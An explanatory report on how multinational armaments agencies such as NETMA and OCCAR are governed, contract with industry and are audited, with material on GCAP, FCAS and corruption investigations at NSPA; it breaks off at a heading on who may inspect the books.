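# Multinational armaments agencies: how they decide, how they contract with industry, and whether their design affects cost and schedule

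## Why governments set up joint agencies to manage weapons programmes

A multinational armaments agency is a public body that manages a weapon several governments are developing, building or maintaining together. It handles the contracts with industry and answers to a board of the paying governments. Two of the main agencies are NETMA and OCCAR. NETMA, a NATO agency, manages the Eurofighter combat aircraft for Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and the Tornado for the same countries except Spain. OCCAR, the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation, is a treaty body outside both NATO and the European Union. Its programmes include the A400M transport aircraft and the Boxer armoured vehicle.

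Governments usually buy weapons on their own. EUISS, the EU's security studies institute, attributes this to differences in geography, military doctrine, industrial policy, alliances and budgets. Heuninckx, in *Collaborative Programs*, put the joint share of EU spending on defence equipment and research at 21 to 27 per cent a year in the second half of the 2000s, or about €10 billion. A few very large programmes can dominate joint spending. The National Audit Office, the UK's public auditor, counted 64 joint programmes with 19 partner countries in 1998–99, and Eurofighter alone accounted for 74 per cent of the money Britain had approved for joint acquisition (*Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation*, 2001).

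Governments run weapons programmes jointly mainly because they can share the cost of a single design. Suppose a fighter costs €20 billion to develop. A country that buys 100 pays €200 million per aircraft for development alone. If four countries buy 100 each, they pay only €75 million per aircraft for development, even if the total development cost rises by half, to €30 billion. Longer production runs should also reduce the cost of building each aircraft.

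Governments also want allied forces to use the same equipment and their own factories to have work, and some like that partners make a programme harder to cancel. But Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, thought the decisive factor was probably that most European states have few alternatives. They can buy complex weapons from the United States or share the cost with each other. For something as expensive as a fighter, only sharing lets them both influence the design and afford the result.

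### What the governments have to settle

A programme's participating states are the governments that pay for it and have a say in it. They need not belong to the agency that manages it. Australia, for example, takes part in OCCAR work without being an OCCAR member. The participating states set out their terms in a programme agreement, usually one or more memorandums of understanding, which lawyers generally regard as not legally binding. According to Heuninckx, such an agreement normally fixes the programme's aims, phases and timetable, how the states will manage it, and how they will divide the costs and the work. A state's cost share is the fraction of the bill that it pays, and its work share is the fraction of the work, by value, that goes to companies on its territory. Governments often want these two fractions to match, a principle called *juste retour*.

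Armed forces that would each have ordered something different must first agree on one specification, and they usually do so by including as much as possible of what each of them asked for. The joint weapon is therefore often more complicated than a national one would have been, which makes it more expensive to develop.

Funding is hard to coordinate because each government has its own budget calendar and elections. Programme agreements also tend to cover one phase at a time (development, then a batch of production, then support), so the states do not know at the start how much they will spend in total, and they must negotiate again before each phase. Heuninckx's primer describes the practical difficulty as needing every participating state to be willing and able to take the same decision at the same time.

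In 2026, the full contract for the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan want in service by 2035, was delayed because the British government was months late with the investment plan that contained its share of the money. *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) reports that the three states kept the companies working with a £686 million stop-gap contract that ran to 30 June. Britain published its plan on the day the stop-gap expired, and the full £4.6 billion contract followed three days later. Japan had publicly criticised the delay but had no way to speed up the British budget.

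Somebody has to choose the companies, decide whose purchasing rules apply and sign the contracts. After signature, a state may cut its order or ask for a different radar, and a cut in one state's order can reopen the division of work among all of them. Somebody also has to handle acceptance, which means testing the finished product against the contract and declaring it good enough to pay for. One state may accept a shortfall that another rejects.

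Finally, the states need terms for withdrawal, because when a partner leaves and stops contributing money, the others must pay more, build less or stop. An agreement between the U.S. Department of Defense and the U.K. Ministry of Defence, for example, has a section on amendment, withdrawal and termination, and separate sections on sales to third parties, liability, the admission of further nations and the settlement of disputes.

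### Three ways to organise the purchase

In the simplest arrangement, the lead-nation model, one state buys on behalf of all. France often led older European programmes, very often with Germany among its partners. The American F-35 fighter is a large current example of this model. The F-35 Joint Program Office is a US government body that also implements the agreement between the United States and its partners. Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts* reproduces the agreement's contracting clause, under which only the contracting officer may give the companies contractual instructions. The partners submit requests that set out what they need.

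When one nation leads a programme, the partners don't have to build a new organisation, because the lead nation already has a purchasing office, trained staff and a body of procurement law. The contractor also has only one customer to deal with. The other states give up much more control than the lead nation does, because they can make requests but cannot direct the contractor. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists what the United States expected to gain from its eight partner countries: a smaller share of the costs for itself, access to foreign industry, and allied forces that could operate more easily with its own.

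States that do not want to put a partner in charge can keep their separate national project offices and have them coordinate. This requires no new body, and each government keeps control of its own money and its dealings with its companies, but no office has authority over the whole programme. Heuninckx describes the looser of the older European structures as very informal and weak. Industry was often just as loosely organised then, so governments sometimes had to manage many separate contracts, and they bore the risk that the companies' work would not fit together. If one firm delivered a wing late and another firm's assembly line stood idle, the governments had to settle who would pay.

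The third possibility is a joint agency, an international body that manages the programme for the participating states on a not-for-profit basis. In the simplest version, the agency signs one main contract with a company or joint venture, the prime contractor, which is responsible for the subcontractors. GCAP follows this pattern. Its governments created a joint organisation by treaty, and that organisation deals with Edgewing, a venture of Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and Japan's JAIEC. Aviation Week's *Edgewing Secures $6B Contract To Advance GCAP Development* (2026) calls Edgewing the prime contractor. Kington reported that Edgewing was due to place contracts with the groups responsible for the electronics and the engines.

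With a joint agency, states avoid having to manage parallel contracts, and no partner has to take orders from another. However, no state can instruct the company on its own, and under many agreements each needs the consent of every other participating state to change anything important. A joint agency also adds overheads. Heuninckx reports that these agencies are generally seen as more cumbersome than a national project office, but fairer and more efficient than the arrangements they replaced. Heuninckx, who worked at OCCAR when the primer appeared, argued that the overheads could shrink if governments delegated more and cut their own project teams.

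The expected savings from a joint agency assume that national teams shrink once it exists. British figures from around 2000 suggest that they were slow to do so. On just over half of the joint projects for which the National Audit Office had reliable data, Britain had more people in its national office than in the joint one. Some of that was reasonable, since only a national office can get money approved at home or look after a national variant of the design.

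Governments still use all three arrangements. The auditors found specially formed international management bodies on over a third of Britain's joint programmes. NATO has given some of its current multinational projects to one of its agencies and others to a lead nation. In Defense News' *Seven questions with the head of international arms manager OCCAR* (2023), OCCAR's director said that whether a joint programme would do better with national offices depends on the nations' "will to cooperate and compromise". The director has an interest in the matter, but the point seems right, because an agency is of little use to governments that will not let it decide anything.

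### Supervising the agency and supervising the company

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to do a job the principal-agent problem. The principal wants the job done, and the agent does it on the principal's behalf. The agent usually knows more about the work and has somewhat different interests, so the principal must either spend time and money on checking or accept decisions that suit the agent. Too much checking also causes problems, because an agent that must ask permission for everything is slow, and the principal ends up duplicating the agent's work.

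A weapons programme under a joint agency has two such links. The states supervise the agency, and the agency supervises the company.

The published complaints about how states work with their joint agencies are mostly that the states delegate too little. According to Heuninckx, national administrations have been unwilling to give these agencies much power and prefer to direct them closely. Governments often negotiate the main contract themselves, while they are still settling the requirements, and then pass it to the agency to sign. The National Audit Office found that the NATO agency in charge of Eurofighter's early development had no clearly delegated authority. It also found that national offices sometimes kept up informal contacts with their home companies, which weakened the joint bodies meant to manage those companies. Answering to several governments makes this worse, because an agency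 that asks them what they want may get different answers.

With this history in mind, the House of Commons Defence Committee warned in *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025) that repeating the structural failings behind some of Eurofighter's delay and cost would jeopardise the new aircraft. The government replied that the GCAP treaty provides for an "empowered" organisation that can take decisions quickly and at the right level. This is an aim that nobody can yet check against results, because the organisation is too new. Herman Claesen, who leads industry work on the aircraft, had told a committee of the UK Parliament that the new body was "similar to NETMA for Typhoon", the British name for Eurofighter. The similarity could be reassuring or worrying, depending on how far one blames NETMA for Eurofighter's problems.

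The relationship between the agency and the company is more familiar, since every government that buys weapons faces some version of it. The company knows what the work really costs and how far behind schedule it is, and the customer needs its own engineers and accountants to find out. Joint programmes are more complicated because the prime contractor is usually a consortium or joint venture whose owners are also its main subcontractors, and some of them compete with each other elsewhere. Heuninckx observes that getting these companies to agree can be as difficult as getting the governments to agree.

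Even rich governments sometimes cannot get their own suppliers to cooperate. On 8 June 2026, France and Germany gave up their planned joint fighter, the centrepiece of a programme called FCAS. According to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), the two countries' leaders had concluded that Dassault Aviation of France and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, would not agree on a joint aircraft. Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* reported that, according to an official in the French president's office, Berlin saw no way to put more pressure on the companies.

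Such pressure is hard to apply partly because governments want jobs and know-how at home as well as a good weapon at a low price. A state with a large factory at stake has reason to side with its own company against the agency it set up to supervise that company.

### From single-programme agencies to OCCAR

European states began to develop arms together in the 1950s, and NATO's own agencies go back almost as far. In 1958 the alliance's council approved a supply and maintenance agency, which did not design weapons, according to the history of the *NATO Support and Procurement Agency*. Agencies for particular programmes became common later. NAPMO's *NAEW&C Programme Management Organisation* describes how a group of allies agreed in December 1978 to acquire a shared fleet of AWACS airborne radar aircraft and created an organisation to manage it. Tornado and Eurofighter each had an agency too.

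NATO's *Logistics Handbook* (1997) lists separate agencies for the NH90 helicopter, the HAWK air defence missile and its planned successor, MEADS, each with its own group of member states. The drawback is that every new agency has to work out its own procedures, and what its staff learn may not reach other programmes. In January 1996 the states behind Tornado and Eurofighter merged the agencies for the two aircraft into NETMA, so that a single staff could serve both.

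The defence ministers of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom set up OCCAR in November 1996 as a standing organisation that could take on one programme after another. At first it had no legal identity, so it could not place contracts or employ people in its own name, and it needed a treaty to change that. The four governments signed the OCCAR Convention at Farnborough on 9 September 1998, Italy was the last to ratify it, in December 2000, and it came into force on 28 January 2001, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation* (1998). Belgium joined in 2003 and Spain at the start of 2005.

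In 2010, NATO leaders agreed to streamline the alliance's 14 agencies. By contrast, Britain, Italy and Japan created a new organisation for a single programme, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), through a treaty that all three ratified in 2024.

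## How NATO programme agencies are built and supervised

Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom could set up NETMA without a new treaty because NATO's founding treaty lets the alliance's council, on which every ally has a seat, create subsidiary bodies. The council gives each body a charter that defines its tasks and powers. The allies that want the weapon pay for the body and direct it. The other allies have little to do with it apart from receiving an annual audit of its accounts.

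### The organisation and the agency

In NATO usage, an "organisation" is the group of participating states, which act together through a board, and an "agency" is the staff who carry out the board's decisions. Formally, the staff are part of the organisation. Under the NATO definition in Sõnaveeb's *NATO Production and Logistics Organisation*, an organisation has a board of directors and an executive body made up of a General Manager and staff.

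NETMA is the executive body of two organisations. All four states manage Eurofighter through NEFMO, and Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom manage Tornado through NAMMO. Each organisation's member states sit on its Board of Directors. A Joint Steering Committee of the same states controls NETMA's work for both programmes, and lower committees and groups of national experts prepare the decisions. Each state has one vote on the steering committee and the boards, however much it pays, and decisions must be unanimous.

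NETMA had 253 posts at the end of 2024, according to its own accounts (NATO, 2025). Three of its divisions work on Eurofighter and one on Tornado, while the others handle contracts, finance, personnel and computer systems for both.

The agency pays the companies with the states' money and carries none of the programmes' financial risk. The Tornado accounts, also published by NATO (2025), show that the three states spent €619 million on the aircraft through NETMA in 2024. NAMMO's income statement nevertheless shows only zeros, because accountants treat it as an agent handling the states' money. NETMA has no capital and may not borrow, so it has to collect contributions from the states before it can pay anyone. At the end of 2024, one of the Tornado states still owed €11.4 million.

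### What the charter supplies and what the states agree among themselves

A memorandum alone gives the states no joint legal identity, but a NATO charter lets the new body use NATO's. For example, the charter of the NATO Communications and Information Organisation, which runs the alliance's networks, makes it an integral part of NATO that shares NATO's legal personality. NETMA is also a subsidiary body, so it should be in much the same position. Under the 1951 Ottawa Agreement, NATO can make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, and nobody can sue it unless it waives its immunity.

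International agencies like these probably do not have to follow national purchasing law or the EU's procurement directives, although the general principles of the EU treaties may still bind them. They therefore need their own purchasing and financial rules. NATO's financial regulations (2016) allow the council to grant a subsidiary body "clearly defined organisational, administrative and financial independence", and the agencies' charters allow their governing boards to adopt their own financial rules. This independence is from NATO's central administration, not from the states that fund the agency.

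NETMA's rules must match NATO's unless the council agrees to an exception. In June 2022 the council let NEFMO and NAMMO depart from several articles on how NATO bodies commit money and carry it over between years. An exception makes sense for aircraft programmes because their contracts can run for many years, while the standard rules assume annual budgets.

Besides the legal identity and the right to make financial rules, NETMA gets a tax exemption. It uses NATO's pay scales and personnel regulations, and NATO's auditors audit it.

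The programme agreements, not the charter, set how many aircraft each state will buy and what it will pay. States sign more of these agreements over the course of a long programme. Tornado's in-service support is based on the fourteenth memorandum in its series, and the Eurofighter states have signed at least seven.

Neither kind of document removes the risk that a state will fail to pay. If a state does not contribute its part of NETMA's running costs, the others "will be expected to provide the necessary funding", according to the agency's accounts. For the much larger Tornado budget, they will only be "consulted with a view to covering any shortages". The Communications and Information Organisation's charter has a firmer rule for a state that leaves. The remaining members take over its share in proportion to their own, unless the board decides otherwise. Each would take on only a small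 addition because every ally belongs to that organisation, whereas the departure of one state from an agency with three or four members would leave a large gap in funding.

A charter can also limit what an agency may agree with outsiders. NAPMA, the agency for NATO's AWACS radar aircraft, had contracts that let it recover some development costs if a contractor later sold the technology to other customers. NATO's auditors thought the charter might require the council's approval for this, because the customers could include countries outside the alliance. NAPMA replied that the contractor would be selling on its own account, so the charter's article on agreements with non-NATO countries did not apply. The committee that reviews NATO audits agreed with NAPMA, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Reports on the 2023 Financial Statements of NAMMO, NAPMA* (2024). The auditors had first raised the matter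 in their audit for 2021.

### From a proposed change to a signature

An air force that wants to modify the Eurofighter first has to persuade the other three, or agree with them that it will pay for a national variant. Experts from the four states and NETMA's engineers work out what the change involves, and NETMA asks the manufacturers' joint company, Eurofighter GmbH, for a price.

Price investigators then examine what the companies propose to charge. NETMA runs a dedicated computer system for this process, which covers the contracts for future Eurofighter modifications. Investigations can recover money as well as prevent overcharging. In 2024, the conclusions of national price investigations on Tornado led the companies to issue more credit notes, which NETMA deducts from its bills.

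A proposed change goes from the working groups and committees to the Board of Directors or the Joint Steering Committee. National delegates need authority from their governments before they agree, and one refusal stops the change. The states can approve some matters in writing without a meeting. NETMA planned to use this procedure for the revision of its financial rules in 2025.

If the year's budget does not cover the change, the states have to increase it. The Tornado states did so in 2024, when they raised their budget by €13.9 million to €675.9 million, mostly for extra engineering work by Panavia, the aircraft's manufacturing consortium. NETMA had helped compile the budget, but the states themselves decided to increase it.

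NETMA signs only after the governments have agreed. ADS's *Eurofighter and NETMA streamline Type and Airworthiness Certification process* (2016) describes one example. The governments wanted to let Eurofighter GmbH take over some of their work certifying that the aircraft was safe to fly. Senior officials from Spain, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom first signed certificates of mutual recognition, and then NETMA's General Manager and the company's chief executive signed the agreement itself.

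Once a contract is signed, NETMA pays as the work reaches agreed milestones. The companies certify some of these milestones themselves, and NETMA's audit team reviews the certificates and inspects government property held at the companies. A joint contract can still allow for national differences. Under a €4 billion support contract between Eurofighter and NETMA, Airbus Germany, Airbus Spain, BAE Systems and Leonardo can each adapt the supply of spares and repairs to the needs of their own country's air force.

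### Who holds the posts and what the General Manager may sign

Four directors lead NETMA, one for each participating state, so eligibility for the top posts depends on nationality. The published accounts do not break down the other posts by country. NETMA pays the directors on NATO scales, a total of €1.1 million in 2024, and does not pay board members.

Having a director from each state presumably reassures governments that someone senior understands their position. It also gives each government a contact inside the management, which could make it harder for the agency to take a common position. The National Audit Office had raised a similar concern about informal contacts between national offices and their home companies.

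The General Manager can commit very little money alone, because NATO's financial regulations require the head of a NATO body to get the agreement of its Financial Controller first, even for expenses in the approved budget. NETMA also has authorisation limits for purchases, which it brought into line with NATO's in July 2024, but neither its accounts nor Tornado's give the amounts. Some exceptions need the states' approval. For example, their Financial and Administrative Committee must approve carrying unspent money into the next year if NETMA has not already committed it to an order.

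These limits matter most for the running of the office. The General Manager seems to have even less discretion over the aircraft, because the states approve the requirement, the budget and the main contracts before anything is signed.

### What NATO's auditors found in 2024

The International Board of Auditors for NATO examines three sets of accounts each year: one for NETMA's running costs and one each for NEFMO and NAMMO. NETMA's running costs were €54.2 million in 2024, up from €51.4 million in 2023. Staff accounted for 81 per cent of these costs. NETMA's managers put the running costs at about 0.9 per cent of everything spent on the two programmes, which they describe as good value. That percentage implies total spending of roughly €6 billion. It excludes the project offices that the four governments pay for themselves, so it does not show the full cost of managing the two aircraft.

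The auditors gave NETMA an unqualified opinion, meaning that the accounts were fair and that nothing had come to their attention to suggest improper spending. They did so only after NETMA corrected an error of €1,499,540. NETMA had recorded travel it paid for on behalf of others as its own expense, and had recorded the matching income too. This overstated expenses and income by the same amount, so no money was missing. But the error was large enough that the auditors would have qualified their opinion if NETMA had not resubmitted the accounts in July 2025.

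The auditors also objected to a purchase of software licences. In December 2024, NETMA paid €220,479 from its 2024 budget for a year of licences, although all but 13 days fell in 2025. NATO's rules require an agency to get permission, called contract authority, before it signs for goods or services that it will receive in a later year, and to charge them to that year's budget. NETMA had not obtained this permission, and its own rules did not explain how to. According to the auditors, €212,626 of the 2024 budget should have lapsed and gone back to the states. The sum is small compared with the cost of a fighter, but the rule protects the states' control over each year's money. NETMA agreed to change its rules.

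NETMA was less willing to accept the auditors' criticism, carried over from the previous year, that it should have invited competing bids for its cleaning and security services. It argued that it had only extended existing contracts, which did not require competition, and that it had since reviewed them and considered the matter closed. The auditors replied that the contracts had no fixed end date and that their prices were revised each year, and they kept the recommendation open.

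The report went to NATO's Resource Policy and Planning Board, which supported the auditors' recommendations, and then to the council. The Secretary General sent it to the allies on 20 November 2025. He wrote that he saw no need for discussion and would assume their consent unless somebody objected within eight days, and nobody did. The council can be this brief because the participating states are meant to have already dealt with any problems through the agency's boards.

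An audit like this checks whether the accounts follow the accounting rules and whether the agency spent the money on what the states had authorised. The auditors look at internal controls to plan their work but give no opinion on how effective those controls are. They also do not judge whether the aircraft cost too much or arrived late.

The 2024 Tornado audit shows how little an unqualified opinion reveals about a programme. Spending rose by 4 per cent, partly because some engineering work planned for 2023 had slipped into 2024. The states also left €57 million of the 2024 budget unspent, partly because contract delays had pushed payments into 2025. The auditors issued an unqualified opinion and made no observations. This was reasonable, because the delays were not accounting errors, but a government that wants to know why the work was late needs another source.

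### NAHEMA, NAPMA and NSPA

NATO has used the same division between states and staff for other agencies, with very different memberships.

| Agency | Organisation it serves | States behind it | What it manages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETMA | NEFMO and NAMMO | Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom (Tornado without Spain) | Eurofighter and Tornado |
| NAHEMA | NAHEMO | A group of European allies, originally France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands | NH90 helicopter |
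| NAPMA | NAPMO | The allies that share the AWACS fleet | Purchase and upgrades of AWACS aircraft |
| NSPA | NSPO | All 32 allies | Purchasing, supply and support of many kinds |

NAHEMA is the agency most like NETMA, since it also manages one type of aircraft for a few states and deals mainly with a consortium of their companies. NAPMA also serves a single programme, but its aircraft are a shared fleet, whereas each Eurofighter belongs to one country's air force. NAPMA has its own financial regulations, and the auditors of its 2023 accounts found that it had not fully complied with the rules on procurement and contracting. It, too, had to resubmit its 2023 accounts to correct material errors. When NATO reorganised its agencies in 2012, it let NAPMA and similar bodies continue until they had finished their task or their states chose to join the new procurement organisation.

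NSPA is much larger and more general than NETMA. It employs around 1,550 people, according to NATO, and oversees more than 2,500 contractors on the alliance's missions. Every ally has a representative on its Agency Supervisory Board. An ally may have no interest in most of what NSPA buys, while each member of NEFMO has a Eurofighter fleet that depends on NETMA's work.

### The investigations into NSPA contracts

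In May 2025, investigators in several countries took action against current and former NSPA employees suspected of corruption. The inquiry extended to Spain and Luxembourg, and NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said the agency was cooperating with the police (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Police also arrested three Belgians. By October, one was still in custody, one under electronic surveillance and one out on bail (TRT World, *Three Belgians arrested in corruption probe at NATO's procurement agency*, 2025).

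The main allegation is that employees sold confidential information to companies that wanted contracts. Africanews' *Probe into alleged NATO defence contract irregularities* (2025) relays an investigation by four European news outlets, which reported that several current and former staff were accused of taking tens of thousands of euros in bribes between 2021 and 2025. Corruption Tracker's *NATO probe and Elbit suspension*, which covers the wider set of cases, puts the corrupt sums at €3.1 million or more.

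The US Department of Justice has announced the indictment of a former NATO official and a Turkish contractor in another bribery case. Prosecutors allege that the official abused a series of NSPA posts. Middle East Forum's *U.S. Indicts Turkish Contractor over NATO Military Construction Contracts* describes these posts as giving influence over the selection, evaluation and oversight of contractors. If that is right, one employee helped both choose companies and check their work, a combination that purchasing offices usually try to avoid.

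NSPA's internal controls found some of the suspected wrongdoing. The Brussels Times' *Former NATO staff targeted in corruption probes* reports that the agency alerted the US authorities, which led to the American indictments and to police operations in Belgium and the Netherlands. In its annual report for 2025, NSPA also credits its internal investigators with triggering several law enforcement operations. The agency has an obvious interest in saying this, but press reports support it.

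According to the press reports summarised in Bursa's *NATO's explosive scandal*, representatives of the states that supervise NSPA could not agree to include an anti-corruption audit in the plan for 2025 and postponed it until 2026. If so, they delayed a check on the agency in the year that police were making arrests. Bursa counts five judicial investigations related to NSPA, in the United States, Romania, Belgium and Luxembourg, and reports that the Americans unexpectedly dropped two of theirs.

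None of these reports concerns NETMA, where the temptation is probably different. NSPA awards many contracts by competition, so a bidder may gain a great deal from knowing its rivals' offers. NETMA places most of its money with the consortia that build its two aircraft. They have no rival bidders for this work, so a bribe to see another company's bid would be of little use, although somebody could still pay for information about what the customer considers a fair price.

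On 17 July 2026, NATO announced that an independent investigator had not substantiated the allegations against NSPA's senior leadership, including its General Manager, Stacy Cummings, and that this case was closed. The investigator's results had gone first to the Agency Supervisory Board, which passed them to the Secretary General.

The separate criminal inquiries have continued. By September 2026 NSPA had a new General Manager, Paula Folkes, and employees and whistleblowers were bringing more cases before NATO's tribunal, according to La Lettre's *NATO's new procurement chief inherits sensitive files* (2026). In October, police arrested five people in Norway and searched premises in Germany and Romania. They suspect a company of submitting false invoices for services to ships on NATO missions and of using an intermediary to bribe officials for better treatment by NSPA. Associated Press'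 *Fraud probe over NATO contracts leads to 5 arrests in Norway* (2026) estimates the loss at about €1 million, though the full amount is still unknown. NSPA had worked with the investigators, according to *Joint Investigation Takes Down Company Suspected of Bribery*, a notice from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinated the operation.

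## How OCCAR is built and what its staff may decide

Article 39 of the OCCAR Convention gives OCCAR its own legal identity, whereas NETMA uses NATO's. OCCAR's members also write its rules and don't need an alliance council to agree to exceptions. The Dutch government's official publication of the treaty, *Verdrag inzake de oprichting van de organisatie voor gemeenschappelijke samenwerking* (Officiële Bekendmakingen), includes the English text.

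Article 9 divides OCCAR into a Board of Supervisors, where the member governments sit, and an Executive Administration, made up of the permanent staff. NATO's programme agencies are divided in much the same way, but OCCAR's founders added several rules to stop the staff from becoming a second body of national delegates. They were more cautious about how much the staff could decide.

### The Board of Supervisors

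Each member state has one voting representative on the Board, formally the defence minister or the minister's delegate. In practice, the ministers send their national armaments directors, the senior officials in charge of buying weapons, according to Impactpool's *OCCAR*, a profile on a recruitment site. The Board meets twice a year and whenever a member asks. It elects one of its members as chair for a year and can re-elect that person once. OCCAR's Director and Deputy Director may attend but cannot vote.

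Article 12 makes the Board responsible for everything that concerns implementing the treaty. The Board decides whether OCCAR will take on a programme, approves the budgets and annual financial reports, and adopts the rules on purchasing, security, staff and finance. Under Article 16, it also chooses the Director for a three-year term and can extend that term once, by up to three years. It appoints the deputy and other senior staff and approves the list of posts.

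Four committees help with this work, covering future tasks and policy, the management of equipment over its whole life, finance, and security. The Board may delegate some of its functions to committees, but Article 17 requires it to keep four: recommending new members, assigning programmes to OCCAR, creating or dissolving committees, and appointing the auditors. Because governments also send their own people to the committees, delegation moves decisions from one group of national officials to another and gives OCCAR's staff no more power.

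The Board decides unanimously except on listed matters, which the members can settle by a weighted vote or a majority of votes. The members try to agree without voting, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2026), the Dutch government's memorandum explaining OCCAR to the lower house of parliament.

### Each programme has its own group of states

Articles 15 and 17 leave decisions about an OCCAR programme to the member states that take part in it. Belgium, for example, has no obvious reason to vote on the naval ships that OCCAR manages for France and Italy. The rule applies both on the Board and on the programme committees, which supervise one or more programmes for their participants.

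The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors modifying Annex IV to the Convention* (2025) reproduces the voting annex in force since March 2017. Under this annex, the participants in a programme also set its decision-making process in their own agreement, with "due reference" to guidelines from the Board. OCCAR is therefore a collection of small groups of governments that share an office and a rulebook, and a state can have a great deal of influence over one programme and none over another.

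States outside OCCAR can also join a programme. Article 38 allows an arrangement that requires the Board to get the non-member's agreement on matters that concern only that programme. The Netherlands, for example, bought 200 Boxer armoured vehicles through OCCAR as a non-member, in a joint purchase with Germany that began in 2006.

Each new OCCAR programme has a memorandum of understanding between the states and a Programme Decision, which settles, among other things, who pays if the work is late or costs more than planned. According to an OCCAR vacancy notice, the central staff prepare the Programme Decision and the invitations to tender, negotiate the contract, set up the office that will run the programme, and support the states in negotiating the memorandum.

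The staff help to draft the terms on which they will later work. They probably have more influence at this stage than their formal powers suggest, because OCCAR's central office negotiates agreements of this kind regularly, while a government may do so only once in many years. For example, the staff could warn the states against decision rules that caused trouble in an earlier programme, though the states would not have to follow the advice.

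### How the staff are supposed to be independent

The Executive Administration consists of a Central Office in Bonn and programme divisions, each of which runs one or more programmes. The divisions work close to the companies concerned, with offices in Munich, Paris, Saint-Nazaire, Madrid, Seville, Rome, La Spezia and Castellammare di Stabia.

Article 20 forbids "dual manning of posts" in these divisions, so a single official, of whatever nationality, does each job for all the participating states. Governments that do not quite trust each other are tempted to put one of their own people next to every important official from another country, so that two people do the same job and each can report home on the other. Having one official should save salaries, and it should also speed up decisions because the official does not have to agree every step with a counterpart from another country.

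Under Article 22, the staff must also declare in writing that they will carry out their tasks conscientiously and will neither seek nor accept instructions about their work from any government or other outside authority. The Director and the deputy make this declaration in front of the Board, which represents the member governments. The member states in turn undertake to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's functions. Staff may not hold a paid government job at the same time.

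OCCAR's recruitment differs from NETMA's, where each participating state has one of the four directors. The Dutch memorandum to the Tweede Kamer also contrasts OCCAR with some NATO bodies, whose members are expected to fill particular posts. OCCAR hires people from its member and partner countries for their proven suitability, and they can stay for about six years, sometimes a few years longer. Nationality still plays some part, because Article 22 requires competence but also "taking due account" of which states take part in current or future programmes.

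These rules are sensible, but I would not want to overstate them.

 

Staff who come from a defence ministry and expect to return to it after six years have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they have signed the declaration promising to refuse instructions. Governments also supply many of the people who work at OCCAR. OCCAR expects its members to make staff available for the divisions that run their programmes, and Italy's defence ministry publishes OCCAR's vacancies on its own website. The treaty's definition of "staff" excludes people on secondment who have no contract with OCCAR, so the declaration may not cover them.

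### What the Director and the programme managers may decide

Article 20 contains the strongest statement of the staff's freedom. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), the official British print of the treaty, gives the programme divisions the powers they need for day-to-day management "with the greatest possible degree of autonomy". They are to give priority to performance, risk and keeping costs down. The same sentence makes this autonomy subject to regulations that the Board adopts. Because the autonomy covers only day-to-day management, a division can run a contract as it thinks best within those regulations but cannot decide that the participating states should buy something else.

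OCCAR has the legal power to sign contracts, and under Article 41 the Board exercises it. The Board can delegate this power to the Director, or keep it and authorise the Director or another member of staff to sign a particular contract. Approving the award is a separate decision, which Article 12 leaves to the Board unless the Board has delegated it to a committee.

The Convention sets no sum below which the Director can act alone. Article 21 leaves the Director's detailed responsibilities to a document that the Board approves, so the governments can widen or narrow them without changing the treaty. A vacancy notice from OCCAR says the Director is responsible for the efficient management of the programmes, "which includes contract awards". This is compatible with the treaty if the Board or a committee has approved the award or delegated the power beforehand, but it does not mean the Director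 can choose any supplier at any price.

The staff nevertheless do much of the work that leads to an award. The Dutch government described the sequence in July 2026 in its answers to questions from members of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2026). The participating countries first decide what they need, in consultation with OCCAR. OCCAR then takes over the project, selects the suppliers, negotiates the contract and supervises the companies during production. The countries remain responsible for bringing the finished equipment into service.

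| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does OCCAR take on the programme? | The Board of Supervisors |
| Does a particular state take part? | That state |
| What must the weapon be able to do? | The participating states, in consultation with OCCAR |
| Which suppliers does OCCAR approach, and what does it negotiate? | The staff, under the Board's purchasing rules |
| Does a company get the contract? | The Board, unless it has delegated the decision |
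| How does OCCAR manage the contract from day to day? | The programme division |
| When do the armed forces start using the equipment? | Each state |

In the Boxer programme, governments decided how many vehicles to buy and OCCAR carried out the decision. The Dutch government decided in 2024 to order 72 more vehicles, and OCCAR signed the contract for them, together with extra vehicles for Germany, on 17 October 2025. But when trials revealed technical defects, OCCAR got the supplier to repair them at the supplier's expense, according to the Dutch memorandum. This would have been harder for an agency that only passed messages between governments and a company.

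OCCAR's management procedure for placing contracts, OMP 5, lets staff use open or restricted competitions, negotiated purchases, or awards without competition. It gives them more freedom to award contracts without competition than the EU's procurement rules do. The EU directive on defence purchasing does not apply to OCCAR's contracts, and the directive's preamble mentions OCCAR by name.

Direct awards matter because there may be only one company that can build a complex weapon. In that case OCCAR tries to reproduce the effect of competition, for instance by agreeing on prices before it signs. A national expert must establish that the prices are fair and reasonable. Article 29 also lets OCCAR ask the member states' authorities to audit prices, costs and quality. This saves OCCAR from employing a large staff of cost investigators, but its staff depend on national governments for some of the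 information they need to bargain with a company.

A company that loses a competition, or that OCCAR did not invite to bid, has a right to know why. It can complain to OCCAR under a review procedure and, if OCCAR rejects the complaint, take it to a Procurement Appeal Board. The staff must therefore be able to defend their choice of supplier to unsuccessful companies as well as to the governments.

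Programme managers also do a lot of reporting. OCCAR's *Programme Manager* (2024), a vacancy notice for a project that will let warships share sensor data about air threats, lists the bodies its manager must keep informed, including OCCAR's Director, a Programme Board, a Programme Committee, the European Commission and various working groups. The manager also leads a working group that keeps in touch with the participating states. Whether this leaves much of the "greatest possible" autonomy presumably depends on how many of these bodies want to be consulted before the manager acts, rather than informed afterwards.

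### Who may inspect the books

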